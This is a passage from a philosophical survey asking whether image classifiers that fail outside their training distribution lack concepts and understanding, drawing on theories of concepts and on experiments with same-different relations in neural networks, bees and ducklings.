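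Peacocke's condition for having the concept *square* starts from how a thing looks to the thinker. If noise or poor eyesight changes how a square looks to someone, their failure to call it square is no sign that they lack the concept. Things may no longer look square to a person with severe agnosia, but that person might still judge correctly if something did. Peacocke also allows a concept to be ascribed to someone who only partly understands it but defers to others, as Putnam does about elms.

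The network fails for a different reason. In Peacocke's account, thinkers make judgements for reasons. A classifier turns pixels into sixteen probabilities, and it is unclear what in that process would count as the look of a thing or as a reason for a judgement. This would be just as unclear if the network recognised the dog in every noisy image of one.

Ruth Millikan's account makes recognition central, so it looks at first like the most helpful one for premise 4. In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), she describes a concept of a dog as an ability to identify dogs again, which lets someone use what they learned from one dog when they meet the next. But she also insists that abilities are fallible. Someone who can swim may not be able to swim in a storm, and someone who can recognise dogs can't do it in the dark. An ability is an ability to do something under certain conditions, which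 depend on how the person acquired it.

On this view, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise has an ability whose proper conditions include that noise, and failing on uniform noise is like failing to swim in a storm. This directly contradicts premise 4. The view may also be too lenient, because a network that had merely memorised its training images could be said to have an ability whose proper conditions are those images. Millikan can reply that identifying a dog again is useful only to a creature that can apply what it has learned about dogs. The pigeon learns that people in photographs mean food, and uses this. The network learns nothing about dogs except which images go with the label, so it has at most part of what Millikan requires.

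Sight is also only one way of identifying a dog. A person with agnosia has lost one way and kept others. Millikan counts hearing or reading the word "elm" as a way of identifying elms, so by her account Putnam has the concept of an elm too. In *Reply to Nick Shea*, Millikan doubts expressions such as "the concept dog" because they align concepts with words. If each thinker just has their own ways of keeping track of dogs, there may be no single concept of a dog that people have and a network lacks.

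### Concepts without recognition

Jerry Fodor rejected the link between concepts and recognition altogether. His argument in *There Are No Recognitional Concepts; Not Even RED* (1998) starts from the fact that people can combine concepts into new ones. Anyone who has the concepts *pet* and *fish* can think about pet fish. So whatever it takes to have the two simple concepts, plus the ability to combine them, must be enough to have the complex one.

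Someone who can recognise examples of two concepts can't always recognise examples of the two combined. They may be good at recognising typical pets, such as dogs and cats, and typical fish, such as trout, but hopeless at recognising pet fish, because a goldfish is not a typical example of either. If having a concept meant being able to recognise good examples of it, this person could have *pet* and *fish* without having *pet fish*. Fodor concludes that no ability to recognise things, even in favourable conditions, is part of having any concept.

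Defenders of recognitional concepts reply that only simple concepts need to involve recognition. Someone could have *pet fish* by combining *pet* and *fish*, with no special skill at recognising goldfish. Fodor's conclusion that there are no recognitional concepts is therefore disputed. But premise 4 requires recognition to be necessary for concepts such as *dog*, and a person with agnosia is a counterexample to that even if Fodor's general argument fails.

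Lovering and Pavlick based their tests on criteria from another 1998 work by Fodor and reached a similar view about networks. In one experiment, they gave each class of shapes its own colour in 99 per cent of the training pictures, then tested the networks on pictures in which colour was no help. The pretrained networks scored about 75 per cent, well below the 98 per cent they scored without misleading colours. Lovering and Pavlick argue that this drop is consistent with having concepts, because a program that stored explicit symbols and estimated from its training data how often each symbol went with each colour could make the same errors. They also tested 150 people on the original shapes, and the most common answer was correct only 63 per cent of the time, partly because people had trouble seeing which edges were fuzzy. They point out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still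 have the concept of a cat.

Putnam's elm example is about words, though it is often cited for the same purpose. He said that his concept of an elm, meaning what was in his head, was the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could identify them. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a lot about it, but comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. A doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis, which he could hold only if he already had the concept of arthritis, even though he applied it wrongly.

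Putnam and Burge explain how someone can have a concept despite poor recognition, but it's doubtful whether their explanation extends to networks. Training on ImageNet corrects a network's answers against human labels millions of times, which is a little like the patient deferring to the doctor. But the explanation relies on the patient meaning to use the word as other people do and still being willing to accept correction. A trained network has no such intention, and its weights no longer change.

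This suggests a better version of premise 4. A person with agnosia and a person who can't identify elms both give other evidence of their concepts, since they can talk, draw inferences and accept correction. A classifier only sorts, so its sorting is nearly all the evidence that it has a concept, and a failure on noise weakens that evidence. This version is plausible, but it shows only that there is less reason to attribute a concept to the network, not that the network lacks one. Evidence from inside the network could outweigh the failure.

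### A different concept instead of none

A network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant may be correctly applying the concept *elephant-like skin* rather than misapplying the concept *elephant*. In that case, it would lack the human concept but still have concepts, and step 5 would not follow.

Freiesleben gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the shape that defines each class, cues that people also use (such as shoelaces), reliable cues that people ignore (such as a typical knitted texture), or accidents of the dataset (such as the background). He doubts that networks learn only such accidents, because features they learn on one task often help with another. He thinks they probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

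It is difficult to find out which concept a network has learned. Kim and colleagues (2018) collect images with and without some feature and train a linear classifier to separate them, using the network's internal responses. The classifier's boundary gives a direction in the space of responses. If moving an image's responses in that direction changes the network's answer, they conclude that the feature influences the network. But Freiesleben points out that if the feature is "basketball" and basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for orange. Raez (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, finds evidence that networks can represent inferential relations between concepts, but also says that our ability to identify the concepts is severely limited.

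Better tools might not solve this, because there is a philosophical problem about what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Fred Dretske discussed it using bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and therefore downwards, away from surface water, where the oxygen would kill them. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can steer them up into that water. It is unclear whether the magnets then misrepresent where the safe water is or correctly represent the local magnetic field.

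Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it. If dogs cause someone to think "dog", and so do foxes seen at dusk, then the thought represents dogs-or-foxes, and the person is never wrong. Dretske had suggested in 1981 that a state represents only what causes it during learning, when a teacher makes sure the examples are right. Fodor objected that a fox would have caused the same response if one had turned up during the lessons. Dretske later proposed instead that a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

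Fodor's own proposal is to compare what happens when each causal link is broken. Foxes make someone think "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped having this effect, foxes would stop too, but a person can learn not to mistake foxes for dogs and still recognise dogs. On Fodor's account, this difference is why the thought is about dogs.

The two proposals give different answers for the cats-and-elephants network described earlier, whose best strategy was always to follow texture. If elephant skin stopped producing the answer "elephant", ordinary elephants would stop producing it too. But elephants painted with stripes might not produce the answer, even though elephant skin still did. By Fodor's test, the network's "elephant" is therefore about elephant skin.

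If function comes from training, a test based on function gives the opposite answer, that the network's "elephant" is about elephants. In the few training images where the texture was typical of the wrong animal, the label still matched the animal shown. Training therefore favoured answers that matched the animal, and following texture was just the best available way to produce them. This test cannot determine which of two features an answer is about when both match the label in every training image, as colour and shape did in the coloured-digit experiment.

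How to describe the error depends on what the network's label "elephant" is about. If it is about skin, the network applied the label correctly. If it is about elephants, the network misapplied a concept, as Burge's patient did. Neither reading implies that the network has no concept. However, both assume that its states represent something, and someone who accepts Evans's constraint would say that representing something is not enough for having a concept.

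The alternative, that the network has a different concept such as *dog-like fur*, explains failures with noise less well than failures with texture. Uniform noise hides dog-like fur at least as well as it hides dogs, so a network with that concept should also be bad at recognising dog-like fur in noise. Redefining the concept as *dog in a photograph without uniform noise* brings back the disjunction problem, because if a concept can be redefined to exclude every failure, nothing counts as an error.

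### Buckner on abstraction

Buckner's *Empiricism without Magic* (2018) makes the best-known philosophical case for convolutional networks. It starts from a puzzle about how people get general ideas from experience. In 1690, John Locke wrote that the general idea of a triangle must cover equilateral, right-angled and irregular triangles, although no triangle can be all of these. George Berkeley ridiculed this. He and David Hume held that people think about triangles in general by using particular triangles as representatives. Hume could not explain how the mind selects suitable examples, and attributed this ability to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

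Buckner's answer relies on how a convolutional network alternates filters with pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small block. Pooling passes an edge's presence and rough position to later layers but discards its exact position. Repeating these steps over many layers gradually removes differences that don't matter to the category, such as size, position and pose, which engineers call nuisance variation.

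He also describes the process geometrically. Each image is a point in a space whose dimensions are the features the system can detect. In the space of raw pixels, the points for chairs and tables are mixed together, because a chair seen from the front may look more like a table than like the same chair seen from behind. Each layer transforms the space until a simple boundary separates the two groups. The general idea of a triangle is then a region of such a space, so it does not have to be a picture with contradictory properties. Related networks run similar transformations in reverse to generate new pictures of chairs from many angles, which makes Hume's faculty somewhat less mysterious.

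Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. He defines one form of representation as more abstract than another, for a given range of tasks, if it tolerates more of the variation that interferes with those tasks. Abstraction is therefore a matter of degree and relative to a kind of variation. The representations of a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs can be very abstract with respect to position but hardly abstract with respect to noise. This graded description fits the experimental results better than an all-or-nothing verdict.

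He claims only that the networks form "conceptualizations", which are one system's own representations of categories. He does not claim that they have concepts in the sense associated with Gottlob Frege, which requires agreement between thinkers and objective standards of correctness. His position is therefore compatible with premise 5 if "concept" is meant in Frege's sense, but it conflicts with the idea that such a network merely has a trick that works on one sort of picture. His later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, argues more broadly that the achievements of deep learning support a moderate empiricism.

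Adversarial examples are an obvious difficulty for Buckner's view. He replies that he wants to explain how mammals in general separate categories in natural conditions, and that a good model need not account for unnatural images. That reply doesn't cover fog, grain or low light, which are natural conditions that mammals handle. The networks' failures in these conditions count against the claim that the networks of 2018 had as much abstraction as mammals, but not against the claim that they used the same general method.

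This kind of empiricism also faces an old objection, which goes back to Edmund Husserl. Any two things are similar in some respect, so a thinker who groups triangles by similarity has to pick out the right respect. That seems to require the general idea of a triangle, which the grouping was supposed to explain. A labelled training set avoids the problem by specifying which images belong together, but the labels rely on concepts that people already had. Even SimCLR, which uses no labels, relies on engineers to choose which alterations to a picture preserve the kind of thing it shows. W. V. Quine's work suggests a further gap, which is that grouping by similarity does not distinguish seeing the same dog twice from seeing two similar dogs. Anyone with an ordinary concept of a dog understands that difference.

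### Boge on proxies for concepts

Boge is more sceptical than Buckner, but he agrees that networks develop something that works like a concept, which he calls a functional concept proxy. Something in a network is a proxy for a concept, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the concept's causal role in every task in the set but fails to play that role in at least one task outside it. A person who votes on a colleague's behalf at a meeting is a proxy in this sense, because they fill the colleague's role there but not elsewhere.

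His evidence includes an experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. They found internal units whose activity matched the presence of trees, and the more of these units they switched off, the fewer trees the network drew. In another study, a network learned to predict the swing of a pendulum. One internal unit's activity matched the damping constant and another's matched the spring constant, although nobody had given the network these quantities. The network could use damping to make predictions, but it had no concept of friction or air to connect damping with.

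The evidence for such units in classifiers is weaker. Freiesleben reviews a study by Bau and colleagues that matched units to the parts of images where people had marked an object. Even the best units shown overlapped with the marked area by no more than about 30 per cent, and the study counted any overlap above 4 per cent as a match. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". In a follow-up, removing units reduced performance on the related class by only about 8 per cent on average. These results count against concepts located in single units, but a network could still spread a concept, or a proxy for one, over many units.

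Boge has two main reasons for denying that proxies are concepts. The first is that a concept can grow through new connections, as when a biology student who has barely heard of epigenetics gradually links it to proteins and diabetes, whereas a network trained to minimise one fixed loss has little scope for this. The second is that the mistakes networks make reveal connections that make no sense. The picture-generating network sometimes put greyish-violet smudges in its bedrooms, and the researchers removed them by switching off the responsible units, not by teaching the network anything. If, for the network, smudges belong in a bedroom as much as beds do, he argues, it is doubtful whether anything means anything to it.

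But people can usually make a false or pointless connection and still have the concept. Burge's patient thought he had arthritis in his thigh, and he still had the concept of arthritis. The definition of a proxy has a similar problem if it stands alone. Putnam could talk about elms as other people do but couldn't pick one out in a wood. His idea of an elm was not a mere proxy, so failing at some task cannot be what makes something one. Whether something is a concept or a mere proxy depends on which connections are missing, and we can learn little about that from an experiment with noise.

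Boge also rejects the suggestion that networks have alien concepts. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive because of a little make-up, he argues, nobody would explain this by saying the officer had an alien concept of the man. In another example, Alex has seen only perfect circles but correctly calls a yellow ellipse round, then fails when the ellipse becomes slightly flatter and darker. Boge would conclude that Alex had merely grouped some stimuli together and lacked the concept *round*.

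This is close to premise 4, but it depends on the change being tiny. Heavy uniform noise is not tiny, even for people, so the argument works better for adversarial examples than for noise. Even adversarial examples have a rival explanation, since Ilyas and colleagues found that the patterns behind them predict labels in ordinary photographs. Boge accepts that such patterns may be useful, and worries that networks could use them to outpace human scientists. If a proxy can track a real regularity that people have no concept for, then a proxy differs from an alien concept mainly in its links to other ideas. Boge also admits that calling such patterns concepts may become "a lot more defensible" for systems that take in several kinds of input, so his argument applies less clearly to vision-language models than to classifiers.

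### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies each account to the network's concept of a dog, the pigeon's concept of a person, the concept of a dog in someone with agnosia, and the concept of an elm in someone who can't tell elms from beeches. The verdicts on the network and the pigeon come from applying the accounts, and these philosophers did not state them.

| Account | What it demands | Noise-trained network | Pigeon | Person with agnosia | Elm and beech |
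|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable sorting | Telling examples from non-examples | Yes, on its own kind of noise | Yes | Not by sight | No |
| Allen | Sorting, and learning from mistakes one detects | No sign of it | Untested | Yes | Yes, with help |
| Newen and Bartels | Several contrasting and combinable properties | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Mostly |
| Evans | Free recombination in thought | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
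| Carruthers | Some recombination | Not shown | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Peacocke | Judging for the right reasons | No | Doubtful | Yes | Partial grasp |
| Millikan | Identifying things again so as to use what one knows of them | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fodor | No recognitional ability | Left open | Left open | Yes | Yes |
| Burge | Enough understanding, and deference to others | No | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |

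Failure outside the training distribution counts directly against having a concept only on the sorting account, and only if the sorting must work over as wide a range as people's does. On the accounts of Newen and Bartels, Evans, and Carruthers, the damaging failures are on new combinations of familiar properties. For Allen, it matters most whether the network can detect its errors. For Peacocke, Millikan, Fodor and Burge, failing on an unfamiliar kind of noise is no reason to deny that a system has a concept. The network still does badly on most of these accounts, and would do just as badly even if it recognised every dog through every kind of noise.

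## Same and different: a test of one concept

On most accounts of concepts, failing to recognise a dog in a noisy picture is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept of a dog. The concept of sameness suits premise 4 better. An animal or a network can sort pictures of dogs by responding to visible features that dogs share, such as fur and a muzzle. Pairs of identical shapes share no such feature. Two identical squares look nothing like two identical stars, and a square can also be half of a pair that differs. A system that has only learned what its training pairs look like should fail on new shapes, while one that has learned the relation should succeed. Researchers who study animals call testing on new shapes a transfer test, and treat passing it as the main evidence that an animal has the concept.

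### Small networks

The usual version of the task for networks comes from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems that Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Each problem has a hidden rule that sorts simple line drawings into two groups. In problem 1, every image contains two closed curves. The answer is "same" if one curve is a copy of the other in a different place, and "different" otherwise. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* explains that a network could solve this by forming a description of each shape and comparing the descriptions. Ordinary classification needs no comparison, because the description alone determines the label.

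Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) argued in *Not-So-CLEVR* that networks without feedback connections struggle with relations that birds, rodents and even insects recognise effortlessly. They describe their experiments in a companion paper, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018). They trained nine small convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on each of the 23 problems. The networks learned many of the spatial problems, such as whether the largest of three shapes lies between the other two. The networks did worse on every problem that involved sameness. In the hardest problem, the two shapes are mirror images. People needed about six examples on average to learn that rule, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

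The problems use different drawings, so the drawings might have caused the difference. Ricci and colleagues therefore made images that could be used for both kinds of task. Each image contained two small patterns of black and white pixels. The matching task was to report whether the patterns were the same, and the spatial task was to report whether they were side by side or one above the other. They trained a four-layer network on 20 million images, ten times for each setting. It always learned the spatial task immediately. On the matching task, more than half of the training runs never did better than chance when the images were more than 60 pixels wide.

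Making the patterns larger did not hurt the networks' performance, even though the number of possible patterns rises from 512 at 3 by 3 pixels to about 560 trillion at 7 by 7. The networks therefore cannot have been memorising the patterns. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned "subtraction templates", filters with positive weights in one region and matching negative weights in another. Such a filter outputs zero when the patterns under the two regions are identical, and usually a nonzero value when they differ.

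Such a filter works for any pattern, but only if the two patterns are a particular distance apart in a particular direction. For patterns 4 pixels wide, there are about 1,400 relative positions in an image 30 pixels wide, 6,400 at 60 pixels and 62,000 at 180. That would explain why larger images were harder and larger patterns were not. Ricci and colleagues conclude that the networks were learning features for particular arrangements, not the abstract rule. They inferred this from the pattern of failures and did not look for the templates inside the networks. A network with such templates could still compare patterns it had never seen, which is one kind of generalisation.

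Thomas Serre, one of the three, suggests in Brown University's *Research identifies key weakness in modern computer vision systems* (2018) that people do better because they attend to one object, hold it in working memory, and then attend to the other. A network that passes an image through its layers once cannot do this. Another of the group's experiments supported his explanation, as a network learned the task easily when it received the two shapes through separate channels.

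### Deeper networks

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They gave it 28,000 images for each problem, compared with a million in the earlier study. They report accuracy above 90 per cent on all 23 problems, including those about sameness. The network has no feedback connections, so the task does not require feedback.

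When Funke and colleagues started from random weights rather than weights trained on ImageNet, accuracy dropped only slightly on nearly all the spatial problems but more on the same-different problems. They argue that people, too, come to the task with a lifetime of visual practice, and that nobody knows how a person without it would do. Network depth also seems to matter. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets exceed 99 per cent on problem 1, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance.

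The same program produced the training drawings and the new drawings used for testing, so these scores are in-distribution results. A method can score highly on such a test without ever treating the shapes as two objects. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes one that solved many of the sameness problems after only 20 training images. Its designers first decomposed each image into waves and recorded each wave's strength. Two copies of a shape form a repeating pattern, which produces peaks in the recorded strengths, so most of the comparison was done before learning began.

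Funke and colleagues' work on a related concept, the closed outline, shows how misleading an in-distribution score can be. They trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from ones with a gap, and it scored 99.95 per cent. People scored 88.39 per cent, though they saw each image for only a tenth of a second. When the lines changed from black to white, people scored 90.52 per cent and the network fell almost to chance. The researchers had adjusted its decision threshold for each new set of images, so a badly placed threshold does not explain the drop. In a caption, they write that the network did not learn the concept of closedness. They are more careful in the main text, where they add that proving the network lacks the concept is as difficult as proving it has it.

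### New kinds of image

Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, properly tested transfer in the deeper networks. They kept the rule of problem 1 but wrote nine new programs to draw the shapes. These produced regular and irregular polygons, open outlines, thicker lines, coloured lines, filled shapes, scrambled shapes, arrows, and bent lines made from two open squares. They trained ten copies of each network on the original curves alone, then tested them on those curves and the nine new types.

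The measure, AUC, is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen "same" image a higher score than a randomly chosen "different" one. Guessing gives 0.5. A ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new curves and above 0.8 on both kinds of polygon and on open outlines, which look most like the training images. It scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on thick lines and scrambled shapes, and 0.7 or less on coloured lines, filled shapes, arrows and bent lines. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same pattern.

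Puebla and Bowers then trained the networks on the original curves and eight of the new types, and tested them on the ninth. Performance improved, but every network still did poorly on bent lines and scored at most about 0.7 on arrows. One of them was a relation network, which compares every pair of positions in the image and was designed for relational reasoning. It scored above 0.8 on the other seven new types.

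For most types, the program makes a "different" pair by drawing a new second shape, so a rough comparison is enough to tell the two apart. For arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes, the second shape has the same parts as the first in another arrangement. The networks' difficulty with these three types may therefore come partly from their weak sensitivity to arrangement, which also shows up in ordinary object recognition, and not only from lacking a concept of sameness.

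Another possibility is that a network has learned to compare shapes but cannot make out filled or coloured ones well enough to compare them. To address this, Puebla and Bowers also trained networks to do a different task with the new type of image. That should have taught the networks to process such images, yet their performance at judging sameness still fell substantially. This makes it more likely that these networks lacked a general way of comparing shapes.

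### Networks with broader training

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, varied what networks had seen before they learned the task. A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer each started from random weights, ImageNet training, or CLIP's training on captioned images. The researchers then trained them on pairs of one kind of image: squiggles, handwritten characters, textured coloured shapes, or photographs of objects. The training pairs used 1,200 objects, none of which appeared in the tests.

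Both designs stayed at chance on squiggles, even in-distribution, when they started from random weights. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs, in per cent, for networks that started from CLIP.

| Network and training pairs | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, squiggles | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ResNet-50, characters | 82.1 | 97.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
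| ResNet-50, photographs | 50.1 | 59.3 | 93.4 | 97.3 |
| Transformer, squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Transformer, photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The transformer trained on squiggles lost hardly any accuracy on the other kinds, though one of its five runs did much worse, which the median does not show. Such models reached up to 90 per cent on photorealistic images of 3D objects without further training. The same transformer trained on photographs was perfect on new photographs and at chance on squiggles. Two different photographs usually differ in colour and texture, so a network trained on them can ignore shape, and then it has nothing to compare when images differ only in shape. A network trained on squiggles cannot rely on colour and texture, because squiggles differ only in shape.

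CLIP's internal responses contained much of the information needed to judge sameness, even without further training. A linear classifier using the transformer's responses was correct on 80 to 100 per cent of new pairs of the kind it had trained on.

In an additional experiment, *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests more recent models on a harder relation, using pairs of samples that share only the number of objects, such as three red squares and three blue triangles. In each of three families of open vision-language models, the larger model matched by relation more often than the smaller one, by 46, 30 and 73 percentage points. Three frontier models with perfect or near-perfect scores on patterns of colour and size did worse on number, so the ability to match by one relation evidently does not guarantee success with another.

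### Learning to learn the relation

The successes so far involved large networks or a great deal of earlier training. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, instead trained small networks from random weights, using the designs with two, four and six convolutional layers that had failed in 2018. They treated the original curves and each of Puebla and Bowers' nine new types of image as separate tasks.

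Ordinary training looks for one set of weights, φ, that minimises the total loss over all tasks:

L = Σ Lₜ(φ)

Meta-learning looks instead for good starting weights, θ, from which a little training on any single task is enough. The method that Gupta and colleagues used minimises

L = Σ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

Here ∇Lₜ(θ) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss on task t rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step in the opposite direction. Training works as follows:

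1. Pick one type of image, such as arrows, and take between four and ten labelled examples, half of them "same" and half "different".
2. Starting from θ, adjust the weights to lower the loss on these examples. This gives φₜ.
3. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on three further images of the same type.
4. Change θ slightly, so that the same adjustment would have led to a lower loss in step 3.
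5. Repeat with other examples and other types.

A starting point that suits only arrows helps little when the next examples are filled polygons. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this pushes the network towards the relation, which all the types share. But a network that had learned the relation would also have a very low loss under ordinary training on all ten types. The advantage of meta-learning must therefore be that it helps training find that solution.

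For comparison, Gupta and colleagues trained identical networks on the same images in the ordinary way. These networks stayed at chance on new images of nearly every type, whatever their depth. With meta-learning, the two-layer network was still at chance on most types, but the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten. When the researchers left each type out of training in turn, the six-layer network scored about 95 per cent or more on seven of the ten. It scored lower on arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes, but still did better on them than Puebla and Bowers' much larger ResNets.

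The comparison with the ResNets is not quite even. In this method, a network adjusts to a few labelled examples before it answers, and it seems to do so for the unfamiliar type too, whereas Puebla and Bowers' networks received no labelled examples of the type left out. A handful of examples is far too few to teach a network the relation from scratch, but it could help the network adapt to features such as filled shapes.

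### From failure to incapacity

Before this result, Puebla and Firestone had concluded from the failures that convolutional networks lack a basic reasoning ability that neither more data nor better training could supply. Puebla told the magazine Nautilus that "it's very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" by themselves, and Firestone had used the task as his example of a failure without an excuse. Funke accepted that the networks had not generalised the concept, but warned against claiming that convolutional networks in general cannot learn it.

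Funke's caution was justified. Gupta and colleagues changed only the training method, keeping the same design and images, and a small convolutional network then transferred the relation to most of the new types. The earlier failures therefore did not show that the design was incapable of this. Researchers who inferred that it was had assumed that no other training method would do better. Arrows, bent lines and scrambled shapes remain difficult, so it is still possible that small convolutional networks cannot learn a fully general version of the relation.

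The later successes came from new networks with different training, so they do not show that the networks that failed had the concept of sameness. A ResNet-50 that compares curves almost perfectly but does badly on filled shapes has, at best, a way of comparing things that look like curves. Its failure is better evidence of a missing concept than a failure to recognise dogs in noise would be, because the concept of sameness is mainly for applying to new things.

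### Bees and ducklings

In 2001, Martin Giurfa and colleagues reported that honeybees can learn sameness. In the method Lee describes in *Same difference*, a bee enters a Y-shaped maze and sees a sample, such as a colour, at the entrance. Each arm then shows another stimulus, and the bee gets sugar solution if it chooses the one that matches the sample. Bees that had learned to match colours could also match patterns by orientation, and could even transfer the rule from one sense to another. Other bees learned to choose the stimulus that did not match.

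The test of transfer from colours to orientations is in some ways harder than anything the networks faced, because the bee must compare orientations after learning to compare colours. It is easier in another way, because the bee sees the sample and the alternatives one after another and so doesn't have to separate the objects itself. Small networks also learned the task easily when they received two shapes through separate channels. A bee might also solve the task by choosing whichever arm looks more familiar after seeing the sample. This strategy would work with any stimulus, but so would a complete set of subtraction templates, which Ricci and colleagues did not count as the abstract rule.

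The standard for success differs as well. Researchers judged the bees by whether they chose correctly more often than chance. A ResNet-50 that trained on curves and scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on thick lines would meet that standard, yet Puebla and Bowers took its uneven results as evidence that it had not learned the abstract relation. Some animal researchers are stricter. In *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, Katz, Wright and Bodily recommend a high criterion, such as performing as well on new stimuli as on familiar ones. The transformer that trained on squiggles comes close to meeting this criterion, as does Gupta and colleagues' network on most types, but the ResNets that trained only on curves do not. Anyone who credits bees with the concept because they beat chance on new stimuli should credit some of these ResNets with it too, or explain how the bees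 differ.

Animals do clearly need less training than networks. Ricci and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik in which newborn ducklings learned sameness from a single example. A newborn has had almost no visual practice, so its brain must already be prepared for the task in some way. A network with random weights has no such preparation. Meta-learning may be a rough substitute, since it also provides a starting point from which a few examples are enough. How quickly an animal or network learns is a separate question from what it has learned.

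### Forty-three geometric concepts

In *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues tested five convolutional networks on concepts such as symmetry, parallel lines and closed figures. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, but not on these concepts. The researchers used a test that Dehaene and colleagues had designed for people without schooling. Each item shows six pictures, and the task is to find the one that doesn't illustrate a concept shared by the other five. The researchers took a network's answer to be the picture that produced internal responses least similar to its responses to the others.

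The best network, ResNet-18, chose correctly 40 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. It got 75 per cent of the items on Euclidean geometry right but only 12.5 per cent of those on geometrical transformations, such as rotation. People also found the first group easiest and the second hardest. Upadhyay and colleagues take this as some support for the view that people can learn such concepts from seeing the world, without being born with them. The evidence is weak because they compared scores on only seven groups of concepts. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. ResNet-18's correlations with people were between 0.52 and 0.60, though another network, DenseNet, reached 0.81 with young children.

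The paper also overstates how far the networks lag behind people. It gives human accuracy as 90.7 per cent for the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people, and 62.8 per cent for American children aged three to six. These figures are actually the shares of concepts on which each group beat chance: 39 of 43 for the Mundurucu and 27 of 43 for the children. The Mundurucu's accuracy cannot have been 90.7 per cent, since they scored 84 per cent on their best group of concepts.

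A low score on this test is also weak evidence that a network fails to represent a concept. The method compares all of a network's responses at once, so differences in size or position can outweigh the property being tested. Training on ImageNet often includes shifted, mirrored or rotated copies of photographs under the same label, which teaches a network to ignore the transformations that some items test. People also knew they were looking for the odd one out, while the networks received no instruction about which differences mattered.

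## Narrow competence and general understanding

The last step of the argument is to infer that a network without concepts lacks understanding. People draw three different conclusions here: that a network which can only sort photographs has no general understanding, that it understands nothing at all, and that other networks, including much larger ones, understand nothing either.

A digit-reading network lacks general understanding almost by definition. It gives one of ten answers to a grid of 784 numbers, and general understanding covers more than digits. This would be just as true of a digit reader that never made a mistake, so experiments with noise aren't needed to establish it. Step 6 is therefore correct, but for reasons unrelated to premises 1 to 5. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats general intelligence as a matter of degree. If understanding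 is also a matter of degree, step 6 means only that the digit reader is near the bottom of the scale.

The claim that the network understands nothing at all depends on an account of understanding in which a system can master one small thing without understanding it. To support the claim about other networks, we would need a reason to think that they all lack whatever the small one lacks.

### Grasping how things connect

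In *Understanding Why* (2015), Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why ice floats can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do both for similar cases, such as whether a cork would float. A pupil who has memorised "ice floats because it is less dense than water" knows why ice floats, but may be unable to do any of this.

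According to Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* (2017), a person who understands a whole topic has connected information about it that is responsive to evidence and that they can use to reason and act. Some of this information may be false. Physicists understand gases partly through the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules. Elgin also gives the example of a child who thinks that people descended from apes. Strictly speaking, the child is wrong, because the common ancestor was not a modern ape, but the child understands evolution better than one who thinks that people descended from butterflies.

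An image classifier does badly on both accounts, because it cannot explain anything and has no information about dogs that it could use for anything except labelling. This verdict does not depend on its failures on noisy pictures. On Elgin's view, understanding can survive a good deal of error, which is a reason to discount those failures.

Hills's conditions may be too demanding, because they favour people who are good at explaining. A mechanic who can find the fault in any engine seems to understand engines, even if he is hopeless at explaining the fault. A weaker condition would require only the ability to get new cases right because one has grasped what connects them.

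### A small network that found a rule

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) adopts something like this weaker condition and distinguishes three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing, such as photographs and descriptions of the same bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting things into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of those facts as they change. Principled understanding means finding the rule behind many facts, which removes the need to memorise them.

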